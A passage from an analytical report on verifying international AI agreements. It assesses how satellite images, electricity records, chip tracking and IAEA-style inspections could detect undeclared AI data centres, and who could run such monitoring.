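| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If Clymer tested the program on 10 large sites, it could find all 10 even if it misses a quarter of such sites overall. Lowering that possible miss rate to 1 per cent would take a perfect score on about 300 sites. There may not be many more than that to test, since Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

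The formula is also valid only if the undeclared sites resemble the tested ones. Researchers can only test a program on data centres they know about, which are probably the more conspicuous ones. Concealment makes a site of any size less likely to be detected, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A perfect score on known data centres therefore supports a narrower claim than their statement that satellites "reliably" detect facilities above 10 megawatts.

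### The cost of false alarms

A program that flagged every building would never miss a data centre, but it would be useless. The number of false alarms is roughly

false alarms = false positive rate × number of other buildings examined

The next table uses invented numbers, because the program's real false positive rate is not among the published results that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. It assumes a country with 100,000 large buildings, of which 30 are undeclared data centres, and a program that finds all 30. (The program would also flag the declared data centres, but the verifier could cross these off.)

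| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged buildings that are undeclared data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 23% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.6% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would be good for many image classifiers, about 33 out of every 34 flagged buildings would not be data centres. The imagery unit that Andersson proposed to the IAEA in 2000 would have handled three cases a week, so 1,000 alarms would have taken it more than six years. An analyst can dismiss an obvious warehouse in minutes, but a factory with a lot of cooling equipment could take much longer.

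Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of such a program, because one that never reported a data centre would classify 99.97 per cent of these buildings correctly.

Even a correctly identified data centre may not be one the agreement covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellites may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings, and suggests cooling as the main difference. But a bank's data centre needs cooling too. If the agreement covered only AI, the verifier would have to investigate every ordinary data centre the program found, as well as the false alarms.

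Epoch AI avoids most of this by starting with documents. To build its catalogue of large data centres, it searches published satellite images for a site it has heard about and, if that fails, uses AI tools to look for a precise address in texts such as permit applications. This cueing leaves far fewer buildings to check, but analysts have no reason to look at a site that nobody mentions, which is what kept the IAEA from finding the reactor at Dair Alzour. Epoch AI told 404 Media that some data centres will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

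### Cooling equipment at three sizes

Cooling also makes large data centres relatively easy to find. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that it is hard to hide the chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of equipment from overheating. Smaller sites need less cooling, and below some size their cooling equipment looks like that of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten trace this change across three sizes of site, using manufacturers' designs and a 2018 US government survey of commercial buildings.

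| Computing capacity | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or a concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Two to six small cooling units with condensers outside | 43% of American commercial buildings have similar equipment |

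Large cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 megawatts, which may partly explain why the program succeeded above that level. The building can be fairly small, because 10 megawatts of computing equipment fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. In the survey, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is an anomaly.

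A 1-megawatt data centre has no cooling towers, and its chillers could belong to a hospital. A 0.1-megawatt data centre fits into a 12-metre container and has cooling units like those of shops and offices.

The argument is convincing for the smallest size but less consistent for the other two. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a cooling tower on a smaller building as unusual because only 3 per cent have one. Yet they call a chiller plant on a small or medium-sized building unremarkable, although central chillers also appear on only 3 per cent of commercial buildings. Even 3 per cent is a lot in a search of a whole country, since every million smaller buildings would include 30,000 with a cooling tower. The useful clue is the number of towers relative to the building's size, so a program would have to compare the two rather than just detect a tower.

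Free Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show cooling fans, since a building of 2,000 square metres covers only 20 pixels. The verifier would have to buy sharper images of every area it searched, or find another way to narrow the search first.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, including from the side. The pictures still show only the outside of the building, so they can't help much if the cooling equipment is ordinary.

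### Looking for steady power use

Electricity records offer another way to search. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night, while a data centre's use is high and fairly constant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes monitoring energy use to detect unauthorised data centres, and notes that economists already use energy data to check economic statistics. It adds that smaller violations may require more precise methods.

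A utility can easily see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and bitcoin miners have such loads too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, or 75 megawatts each on average. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts could go unnoticed among the millions of medium-sized commercial customers in the United States.

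Combining electricity records with images would reduce false alarms. If the images produced 1,000 and the records ruled out 95 per cent of them, 50 would remain. This calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe them. But they list hospitals, hotels and supermarkets among the buildings that could be confused with a 1-megawatt data centre in both images and electricity records. A hospital that an image program mistakes for a data centre is therefore more likely than other buildings to be mistaken for one in the records too, so more than 50 false alarms would probably remain.

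The electricity records also have to come from the utility, and a government that wanted to hide an undeclared site could refuse to release them. But a verifier can buy satellite images without asking anyone in the country.

### Detection limits and proposed rules

Whether a limit of 10 megawatts is good enough depends on what an agreement would regulate. Koopmanschap and Barten list thresholds from several proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would monitor anything above 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would each require a licence for data centres above one threshold and ban those above a higher one. Both give their thresholds in operations per second, which the table converts using the same 8-bit figure for one H100 that Epoch AI uses.

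| Proposal | Rule | Size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | Monitoring above 16 H100s | 16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence above 10^17 operations per second | about 50 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licence above 10^18 | about 500 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Ban above 10^19 | about 5,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Ban above 10^20 | about 50,000 |

Only the last of these is above the 10,000 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. If the proposals count 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs about half as fast, the numbers in the last four rows double, and the ban in *A Narrow Path* falls right at that threshold. Satellite searches could therefore help enforce a ban on very large data centres, but would be close to useless for finding small unlicensed ones.

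The gap is likely to grow. The program detects buildings and cooling equipment, which depend on power, but the rules concern computing. Newer chips do more computing per megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better training methods to reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model, so an agreement would have to lower its thresholds over time while more and more computing fit into a small building.

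### Counting the chips instead

Another approach is to work out how many AI chips exist and subtract those whose locations are known. Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's data, starting from a world total of 20.2 million chips. These are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

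| Group | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | 20.2 | 100% |
| In data centres that Epoch AI has located | about 3.0 | 15% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, including smaller known companies and unknown ones | 3.36 | 17% |

The second row overlaps with the others, since most of the chips in located data centres also have a known owner. Epoch AI's catalogue covers only large sites, so the 15 per cent figure does not measure how much a determined search could find. Both the catalogue and the world's stock of chips have grown since.

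Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents could be traced with more work, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre. The limit is very loose, because it would allow a hidden data centre with nearly as much computing power as Colossus 2.

The limit also assumes that every chip traced to a company is at a declared site, which a verifier could not safely take for granted. At least 12.7 million of the H100-equivalents traced to a company are outside the data centres in Epoch AI's catalogue. Most are presumably in ordinary commercial use, but if one of these companies left a site off its declaration, the chips there would not be among the missing million.

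Timing also makes the accounts less exact. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, assuming chips take three months to go into use. The other 4 million were in transit, in storage or waiting for installation. That is almost as many as the 4.5 million not traced to a company, so a verifier who compared sales with working data centres could easily mistake an ordinary delay for a large hidden stock. Inspectors who calculate material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant have a similar problem, but they can measure what is in storage.

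### Tracking chips or searching for sites

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper, describes two ways to check that undeclared locations hold few advanced chips. A verifier can try to detect chips on their way there or find them after they arrive.

AI chips are easier to track before they reach a data centre because very few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The agreement would normally prohibit transfers anywhere else and halt production at any factory that the verifier couldn't monitor.

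Tracking chips works about as well for 100 chips as for 100,000, because the verifier follows each one individually. Searching for hidden data centres gets harder as the sites get smaller, because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary and more buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore consider this search the part of verification most likely to fail when thresholds fall. They see fewer difficulties in tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres.

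Totals alone would not be enough to find small sites. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents holds about one in 20,000 of the world's stock, and no estimate based on sales figures is that precise. The verifier would need a record of each chip and a way to confirm its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the procedures for tracking a chip's location are fairly simple, but warns that operators could falsify the results and that current chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

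Experience with export controls also suggests that some chips would escape tracking. The American think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model extrapolates from known cases, so the true number could be far from the median. No international body was tracking individual chips at the time, and a system that did might lose far fewer. But even a system that lost 1 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents would lose 200,000, as many as Colossus had in early 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate.

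That is the best argument for using both chip tracking and satellite searches. If 200,000 missing H100-equivalents ended up in one place, the site would need well over 100 megawatts, and analysts would have a good chance of recognising its cooling equipment and substations. Tracking would also make false alarms less of a problem, because if a country had no unexplained chips, the verifier would have less reason to investigate every building the program flagged.

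*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests getting further clues from suppliers, since data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Analysts could use an unexplained order for large chillers to work out where to look, much as they can use trade data to look for a nuclear plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes using customs records in the same way. Inspectors would then have to visit suspicious sites. They would also need to check declared data centres against their building plans, because satellite images and supplier records could not show whether one contained more chips than its operator had reported.

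Tracking from the factory also does not cover the chips that companies bought before an agreement began. Operators would have to declare these, and the verifier would have to find any they left out. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the verifier would need to search only once, when the agreement took effect, if tracking worked perfectly from then on. In practice the verifier would probably have to keep searching for years, since it could not be sure that the first search had found everything or that no new chips had gone missing.

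## What carries over from nuclear sites to data centres

A search for undeclared data centres would probably combine tips, satellite images and visits, as the IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear sites does. The table compares the three nuclear cases with the three attempts to observe data centres.

| Case | Who pointed to the site | What images showed | What took a visit or another source | Outcome |
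|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | The state declared most of the older facilities in 1992; American intelligence pointed to two waste sites | Waste stores, new buildings, cooling water, smoke from a steam plant | Dates of plutonium separation (samples); centrifuges (North Korean photographs) | No inspectors since 2009; stocks still unknown |
| Syria | Governments, seven months after Israel bombed the reactor | When construction began, the building's size, the removal of rubble | Uranium particles, 73 tonnes of uranium metal, the purpose of three related sites | A new government cooperated; the Board ended its finding of non-compliance in 2026 |
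| Iran | An exile group (Natanz); other governments (Parchin) | Halls before builders buried them, earth-moving at Parchin, traffic at the Isfahan tunnels | Centrifuges at Natanz, the foreign origin of uranium particles, the size of the uranium stock | Iran confirmed the purpose of Natanz in 2003; Parchin stayed partly unexplained; the IAEA has not checked the highly enriched uranium since June 2025 |
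| Ajman | The builder's own announcement | Work under way by October 2024; an unfinished steel frame in August 2025 | The number of halls, their power, what the builder meant by "steel structures" | The builder postponed the opening; no published records settle the steel claim |
| Colossus | The company, the utility and residents | Substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines | The number and type of chips, how much power they use | Company statements supplied chip numbers; officials approved 15 turbines |
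| Clymer's program | Nobody; the software works without a tip | All sampled data centres above 10 megawatts, none of the four smaller ones | Whether a flagged building holds AI chips | The test covered only known data centres |

### Where the tips came from

Image analysts have found hardly any undeclared nuclear facilities by searching. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker of Stanford University counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be such facilities. None of the four investigations began mainly through the agency's routine work. Intelligence agencies supplied most or all of the leads in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the IAEA had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

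This count slightly understates the IAEA's role, because the agency's own samples in North Korea had revealed undeclared plutonium before American images suggested where to find the waste. The count also includes almost no states with an Additional Protocol, so it can't show whether wider access makes the agency less dependent on tips.

For now, analysts who study data centres get plenty of tips, because companies advertise their largest sites and neighbours complain about them. An operator breaking an agreement would avoid publicity, so the Ajman and Colossus cases probably make this step look easier than it would be.

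Analysts can look around the sites they already know instead of waiting for a tip or searching a whole country. They noticed the newest enrichment building at Yongbyon because they were already watching the complex. In Iraq, according to Baker, the secret programme operated in buildings next to declared facilities. At the time, the IAEA measured its success mainly by how many of its inspection goals it met, and von Knebel points out that Iraq scored 100 per cent. A verifier that reported only the share of declared data centres it had checked would repeat this mistake.

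Satellite images of the area around known data centres would be fairly cheap. A 5-by-5-kilometre square around each of 1,000 sites comes to 25,000 square kilometres in total, which would cost $375,000 to photograph once at $15 per square kilometre. An operator might want to put undeclared chips near a declared site, where power lines already exist and extra lorries attract little attention. But an operator who expected these checks could build elsewhere, so the verifier would still need other ways to search.

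### Questions and visits

In most of the cases, images raised a question that somebody had to answer on the ground. Under a comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can pursue such a question in two ways, by asking the state for more information or by requesting a special inspection. Special inspections are rare because, in practice, the agency needs credible evidence of a violation before it requests one.

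Asking a state questions can be useful even if it lets nobody in, because the IAEA can check the answers. Baker gives two examples. Syria said it had bought some material for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Iran said there had been no activity at a suspected location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images contradicted this.

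An AI agreement could give its verifier a similar right to ask questions. Nobody had such a right to question Khazna about its steel claim. Operators would probably accept a duty to answer questions more readily than one to admit inspectors.

Some arms control treaties did not involve site visits. In the 1972 SALT I agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missile launchers. They used satellites and, Baker presumes, spies to check each other's compliance. This was possible largely because launchers are big enough for satellites to count. The two countries accused each other of violating treaties of this kind, but never of massive violations of a treaty they had ratified.

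Negotiators could apply the same idea to AI by limiting a site's cooling equipment or substations instead of its chips. Satellite images could then reveal many violations without a visit. But the limit would have to fall as chips improved, and it would be hard to enforce at small sites.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite images as one element of verification and says that the IAEA's imagery team shows that they work. The recommendation is sound, but the existence of a team is weak evidence that its methods work, since the IAEA had one for most of the time Syria was building its reactor and did not detect the construction. The correct identification of the new enrichment building at Yongbyon is better evidence.

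### How distinctive the buildings are

Some nuclear sites are harder to recognise than data centres. The Syrian reactor looked like a plain box from above, and enrichment plants have few outward signs of their purpose. A 100-megawatt data centre, with its rows of cooling fans and a substation, is more conspicuous than many enrichment plants.

Monitoring AI data centres by satellite is difficult because so many similar buildings are legal. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could identify even very large data centres without already knowing their locations, because the buildings may be too generic. It also describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Clymer's results suggest that this assessment is somewhat pessimistic for large sites, but even a correctly identified data centre may have nothing to do with AI.

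An agreement could remove many of these innocent look-alikes by requiring operators to declare every data centre above a certain size, whatever its use. A bank's undeclared data centre would then be a violation instead of a false alarm. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements similarly require states to declare civilian nuclear material, so the IAEA can find a breach without proving that a state wanted weapons. For data centres, the verifier would still have to rule out factories and warehouses, and many companies with no interest in AI would have to file reports.

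The number of sites would probably be manageable. The IAEA has about 700 facilities under safeguards, according to Baker, and Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were a similar number of data centres above 10 megawatts, between 335 and 1,325. Companies have built many more since then. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections in 2019, enough to visit 1,000 data centres nearly three times a year, though inspecting a data centre might take more or less work than inspecting a nuclear facility.

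### Time to build and time to respond

The faster a site is built, the fewer chances a satellite has to record it before its roof is on or its equipment is running. The table is again based on one clear image every ten days.

| Site | Construction time | Clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Syrian reactor | About 6 years, still unfinished | More than 220 |
| Large data centre | 18 months, at the fast end of the usual range | About 55 |
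| New enrichment building at Yongbyon | Less than 6 months for the exterior | About 17 |
| Colossus, in an existing building | 109 days from the first visible work to Epoch AI's first estimate of computing capacity | About 11 |

A company that converts an existing building into a data centre can start operating very quickly, although data centres are not always faster to build than nuclear sites. Yearly declarations would be too slow for a site like Colossus. Under the Additional Protocol's timetable, an operator who built and started a data centre between April and August 2024 would not have had to report it until May 2025, nine months after it began running.

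Krawec describes a voluntary IAEA scheme under which states can report more often, for example monthly or quarterly. An AI agreement could require frequent reports while a site is being built. Analysts could then compare each report with images from the same weeks.

A verifier would also have less time to respond. Google trained PaLM, a language model it published in 2022, on about 6,000 chips over two months, according to Baker. At Natanz, five months passed between ElBaradei's first questions and his visit, which is long enough for a data-centre operator to complete two training runs of PaLM's length and copy the models elsewhere. Closing the data centre afterwards would prevent further training there but would not remove the copies.

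### What running equipment reveals

Reactors and computer chips both produce heat that has to leave the building, so satellite images can sometimes suggest whether a reactor or data centre is running. However, the Federation of American Scientists considers optical images better for following a data centre's construction than its operation.

A reactor like the one at Yongbyon makes plutonium when it runs, whatever its operator intends, so inspectors who know it is running also know something about what it produces. A data centre at full load may be training an advanced model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, and an image of its cooling fans does not show which.

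A data centre is like an enrichment plant in that the building's appearance doesn't show what it is being used for. An enrichment plant looks the same whether its centrifuges make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. Inspectors there can measure the uranium, but at a data centre they would need a way to check the computing itself.

### An equivalent for uranium particles

Samples can settle some doubts about a nuclear site years after the event, as they did at Yongbyon and in Syria. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI, because chips do not leave traces of their calculations on nearby surfaces.

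Other doubts would be easier to settle. An inspector who gets inside can usually see at once whether a building is a data centre. Baker suggests that inspectors look for undeclared chips by counting the chips in the server rooms, checking the identification numbers of a sample and searching rooms that supposedly contain none. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms.

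They would not have to examine every declared chip. If an operator has declared N chips, and M of them are missing or altered, the number that inspectors have to check at random is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the chance of finding at least one problem. For a site with 200,000 declared chips, of which 10,000 are missing, checking 45 gives a 90 per cent chance. This assumes that inspectors choose the chips, that the operator cannot quickly bring in replacements, and that an altered chip is recognisable. As with the IAEA's formula for nuclear containers, the sample can only test items on the operator's list.

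Finding out what the chips have been doing is harder. The closest equivalent to a uranium particle may be a tamper-evident log, a record of a chip's activity that would reveal attempts to change it. Baker mentions such logs as one way to build verification into hardware. Uranium leaves traces whether or not anyone wants it to, but a log has to be designed, installed in advance and protected from the operator. Current chips are probably not secure enough for this.

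The log would also be on the chips, which an operator could remove before a visit. The empty hall might still have its cooling and electrical equipment, so inspectors could conclude that it had been a data centre, but they could not tell which models it had trained.

Even if the technology worked, companies would worry about exposing their models and customers' data. Baker points out that states accepted comparable risks in nuclear arms control. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted objects on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the objects' design. He concludes that the main foreseeable problems with using hardware to verify AI agreements could become manageable if researchers first develop secure, affordable methods that protect private information. He also wants states to start with a limited verification system that they can strengthen later.

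States might plausibly accept the system, but the evidence that it would catch violations is weaker. Baker reports no known major failure of comprehensive safeguards combined with an Additional Protocol. But he also describes this combination as nearly untested against secret facilities, because no state is known to have built or operated a secret nuclear fuel plant while its Protocol was being applied.

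### Krawec's ratings of IAEA tools

Krawec compares 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. She considers how technically difficult each would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would support it and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail and rates their overall feasibility as follows:

- a database of public information: high;
- voluntary reports by AI developers: medium;
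- compulsory inventories of the hardware in data centres: low.

The database would be modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which searches for selected keywords and collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts. New material arrives twice a day. The software labels each item by country and facility and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items and correcting labels.

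An AI version could collect patents, announcements of new models and information about shipments of computing hardware. Krawec rates it highly because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies. Parts of it already exist. The Federation of American Scientists lists several public catalogues of data centres, including Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, although their accuracy and completeness vary.

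Such a database would be especially useful to image analysts for deciding where to look. A shipment of chillers to an unfamiliar address, for example, might be a reason to order an image. But the database would miss sites that left no public record, and an operator could plant false information in it.

Voluntary reports would give analysts more claims to check. Krawec suggests that developers could publish summaries of their computing use, incident reports and safety test results. Satellite images could help check only a small part of this, mainly whether a company had enough power and cooling for the computing it reported. Companies might cooperate to avoid stricter laws, but they could leave out anything they wanted to hide.

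These ratings reflect how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would reveal. The hardware inventory received the lowest rating, yet it would show the number and type of chips at a site if inspectors could check it.

In this comparison, Krawec left satellite observation of data centres to further research. Her study for the Federation of American Scientists took up the part on optical images.

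### Which objections apply to satellite images

Many critics reject the IAEA as a model for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the technologies are too different for the nuclear model to work well. Krawec replies that such critics usually judge the organisation as a whole, while she examines its tools separately. The distinction is useful because an objection to a global AI regulator may have little to do with satellite images.

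Stewart (2023) argues in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that states need to agree that a danger is credible before they act together. He thinks it is less clear how AI could cause a catastrophe than how nuclear weapons could. This is a good reason to doubt that states will soon accept inspections. Analysts can still study data centres without a treaty, as Krawec and Epoch AI have done, but nobody is obliged to answer their questions.

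Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises an article that raises two further objections, that private companies dominate AI and that AI is intangible. Private ownership makes little difference to satellite monitoring. Nuclear safeguards also cover many private energy companies, with states responsible for their compliance. Intangibility is a serious problem for rules about AI models, but a much smaller one for rules about large data centres.

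In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and they would prefer to govern it through standards bodies and existing institutions. This range of uses is a problem for image analysts, because most large data centres do legitimate work. A rule requiring operators to declare all large data centres would leave fewer legitimate sites that could be mistaken for suspicious ones, but it would not reveal what any site was computing.

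Horowitz and Kahn also say that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect that Chinese companies could eventually match today's leading manufacturers. Their point mainly concerns whether a group of states could keep chips away from others. Satellite images can help locate a large data centre however its owner got the chips. If chip controls failed, verifiers would have more reason to search for buildings.

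They also argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the military and economic value of AI increases gradually with its performance. This makes it harder to choose a threshold for AI. The IAEA can base its significant quantity on the material needed for one weapon, but no number of chips marks a similarly clear line. Images are also poor at detecting a small excess over any limit, because estimates of computing capacity are so uncertain.

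The objection that most directly affects the use of satellite images is that AI can become more efficient. Horowitz and Kahn point out that better algorithms can improve AI without more computing power. They add that freely available models only slightly behind the best may be good enough for most business, criminal and military uses, so states would have less reason to collect large numbers of chips. If useful models need fewer chips, more of the relevant data centres will be too small to recognise from above. But companies have continued to build larger sites, including Colossus 2, for the most advanced models, and analysts can still see those in satellite images.

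## Who could run an imagery team for AI agreements

If governments agreed on rules for data centres, someone would have to buy images of the sites, interpret them and report the findings. The IAEA's analysts can do this for nuclear sites partly because states send declarations to compare with the images, inspectors can ask to visit, and the Board of Governors can act on the result. Today, an imagery team for AI would have no such declarations, inspectors or board.

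As announced, two agreements from September 2026 still do not oblige anyone to declare data centres to an international verifier. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The table compares four possible homes for an imagery team.

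| Option | Access to images | Trust from rival states | Confidentiality | Power to demand a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state's own satellites | Excellent for a few large powers, poor for most states | Low, because rivals cannot check the evidence | Strong, but this makes findings hard to share | Only if an agreement grants it |
| A team inside an international body | Commercial images, plus whatever states provide | Potentially the highest, if rivals help staff it | Depends on its rules and on member states | The body's inspectors could have it |
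| The EU Satellite Centre | Commercial images and some from European governments | Good within Europe, doubtful elsewhere | Established procedures for sensitive work | None |
| Independent researchers | Free and commercial images | Varies, but anyone can check published work | Low, since they aim to publish | None |

### States using their own satellites

A state could use its national technical means, which are its own satellites and other remote sensors, without any new organisation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists satellite observation among the methods that a state can use without the approval of the state it suspects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the superpowers relied on such means for their arms control agreements of the early 1970s.

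Satellite images would be less useful for many AI rules. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues expect satellites and spies to show broadly what another state is doing, such as investing in computing or power. Verifying rules about the computing itself would need the other state's cooperation. They think states could do this after about five years of serious work, by installing special hardware in data centres and building a shared data centre that all sides have checked.

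*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is similarly cautious. It describes six ways to verify compliance, each of which could in principle be enough by itself. National intelligence is one of them, but satellite images are only a less robust supplement. The paper also warns that other countries would struggle to verify a national intelligence agency's findings.

North Korea made that objection in 1993, when it dismissed American images as the work of a hostile country. China could respond in the same way in a dispute over a Chinese data centre. The United States might also withhold its best images because they would reveal what its satellites can do. States without such satellites would have to decide which of the two to believe.

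### France's proposal of 1978

France tried to solve this problem for arms control in 1978, when it proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency to a special session of the United Nations General Assembly on disarmament. The agency would have given all states access to satellite evidence that the two superpowers largely kept to themselves.

A group of UN experts studied the plan and found it technically feasible. The agency could have started as a centre for analysing images from other sources, then built ground stations to receive satellite data directly, and finally launched its own satellites.

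Neither superpower supported the proposed agency. The Soviet Union held that verification belonged to the parties to each treaty, and both countries would have lost an advantage if everyone else could see similar images. Without their support, the agency would have lacked the most experienced analysts and the best images, and nobody sold sharp images at the time.

Commercial satellites have since removed part of this obstacle. The IAEA's imagery team resembles the first stage of the French plan, though it covers only nuclear safeguards, and it did not need secret images from either superpower. But an AI team would still need political support from the United States and China, because they have many of the data centres it would have to check.

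### A team inside an international body

An international team could use commercial images that the United States and China can also buy. If the team reported an undeclared data centre in Texas, American analysts could order the same image and point out any mistake. Both countries could also send analysts to the team, so that neither would have to rely on the other's interpretation of the images.

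The IAEA would be an awkward choice to run the team. It has experienced image analysts, but its mandate is nuclear, and a dispute about data centres could make states less willing to cooperate with nuclear safeguards. A new AI body could copy the IAEA's methods without this risk, though it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

Several proposals include a body that could house such a team. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests an International AI Agency that would develop in phases, with trial inspections of data centres in a later phase. These inspections would cover only the largest computing clusters and be designed to protect trade secrets. According to the paper, American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing such secrets. Satellite images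 are easier for companies to accept because they show only the outside of a building.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining audits of data centres with checks on cloud customers and tamper-resistant monitoring of chips. Satellites and energy data might help flag unauthorised clusters. The paper calls the IAEA a vital role model and credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants. This gives the agency too much credit, because an exile group had publicly named Natanz before inspectors went there.

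### The EU Satellite Centre

An existing organisation, such as the EU Satellite Centre near Madrid, could start sooner than a new one. The centre analyses images for the European Union's foreign and security policy. It has also supplied images to outside organisations, including the international monitors who observed the conflict in eastern Ukraine before 2022.

The centre has trained analysts and procedures for handling secrets, but it answers to EU governments. Those governments regulate AI companies and want their own to succeed, so the US or Chinese government could question its neutrality. The centre also has no inspectors. It would be better suited to a limited task, such as training analysts or giving a second opinion when two governments disagree about an image.

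### Independent researchers

Researchers outside government are already doing some of this work. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres shows that a small organisation can follow many sites at once. A public database like the one Krawec proposes would help others do the same. The company SemiAnalysis also sells a data centre model based partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

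Publishing lets others check the work, but it does not make the researchers neutral. The Federation also recommends that policymakers use images to monitor data centres in less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. This is reasonable advice from an American organisation, but those three governments are unlikely to accept the Federation as an impartial verifier. Independent researchers also cannot require an operator to answer questions, and they may run out of funding.

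### Whether to publish a finding

Independent analysts also have to decide what to make public. Puccioni and Ashdown's *Raising standards* describes a July 2019 meeting in Colorado where analysts, satellite companies and journalists discussed this. Intelligence agencies generally require a second person to check an analysis before circulating it. Analysts outside government have no formal accreditation and few trained colleagues who can review their work, and competitors are sometimes reluctant to help.

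Even a correct finding can cause harm. In March 2011 the magazine publisher Jane's received an image that showed damage to more of the Fukushima reactors than the Japanese government had admitted. Publishing it would have informed people near the plant, but it might have caused panic during the evacuation. Jane's had to weigh these effects as a press deadline approached.

Published findings can also show those being monitored what to hide. Western media reported in 2013 that images showed hot water coming from North Korea's 5 MW reactor. According to Puccioni and Ashdown, North Korea then tried to conceal the cooling line. The IAEA still relies on that discharge to tell when the reactor is running, and would have lost this evidence if the concealment had succeeded. A data centre operator who reads that analysts estimate power by counting fans could move the cooling equipment indoors.

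States can also use the attention that images attract. In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket during the minutes when one of the few high-resolution commercial satellites was passing overhead, which suggests that it wanted the launch to be photographed. In 2014 Russia blamed Ukraine for shooting down a Malaysian airliner and presented images as evidence, which the investigative group Bellingcat showed were altered and misdated.

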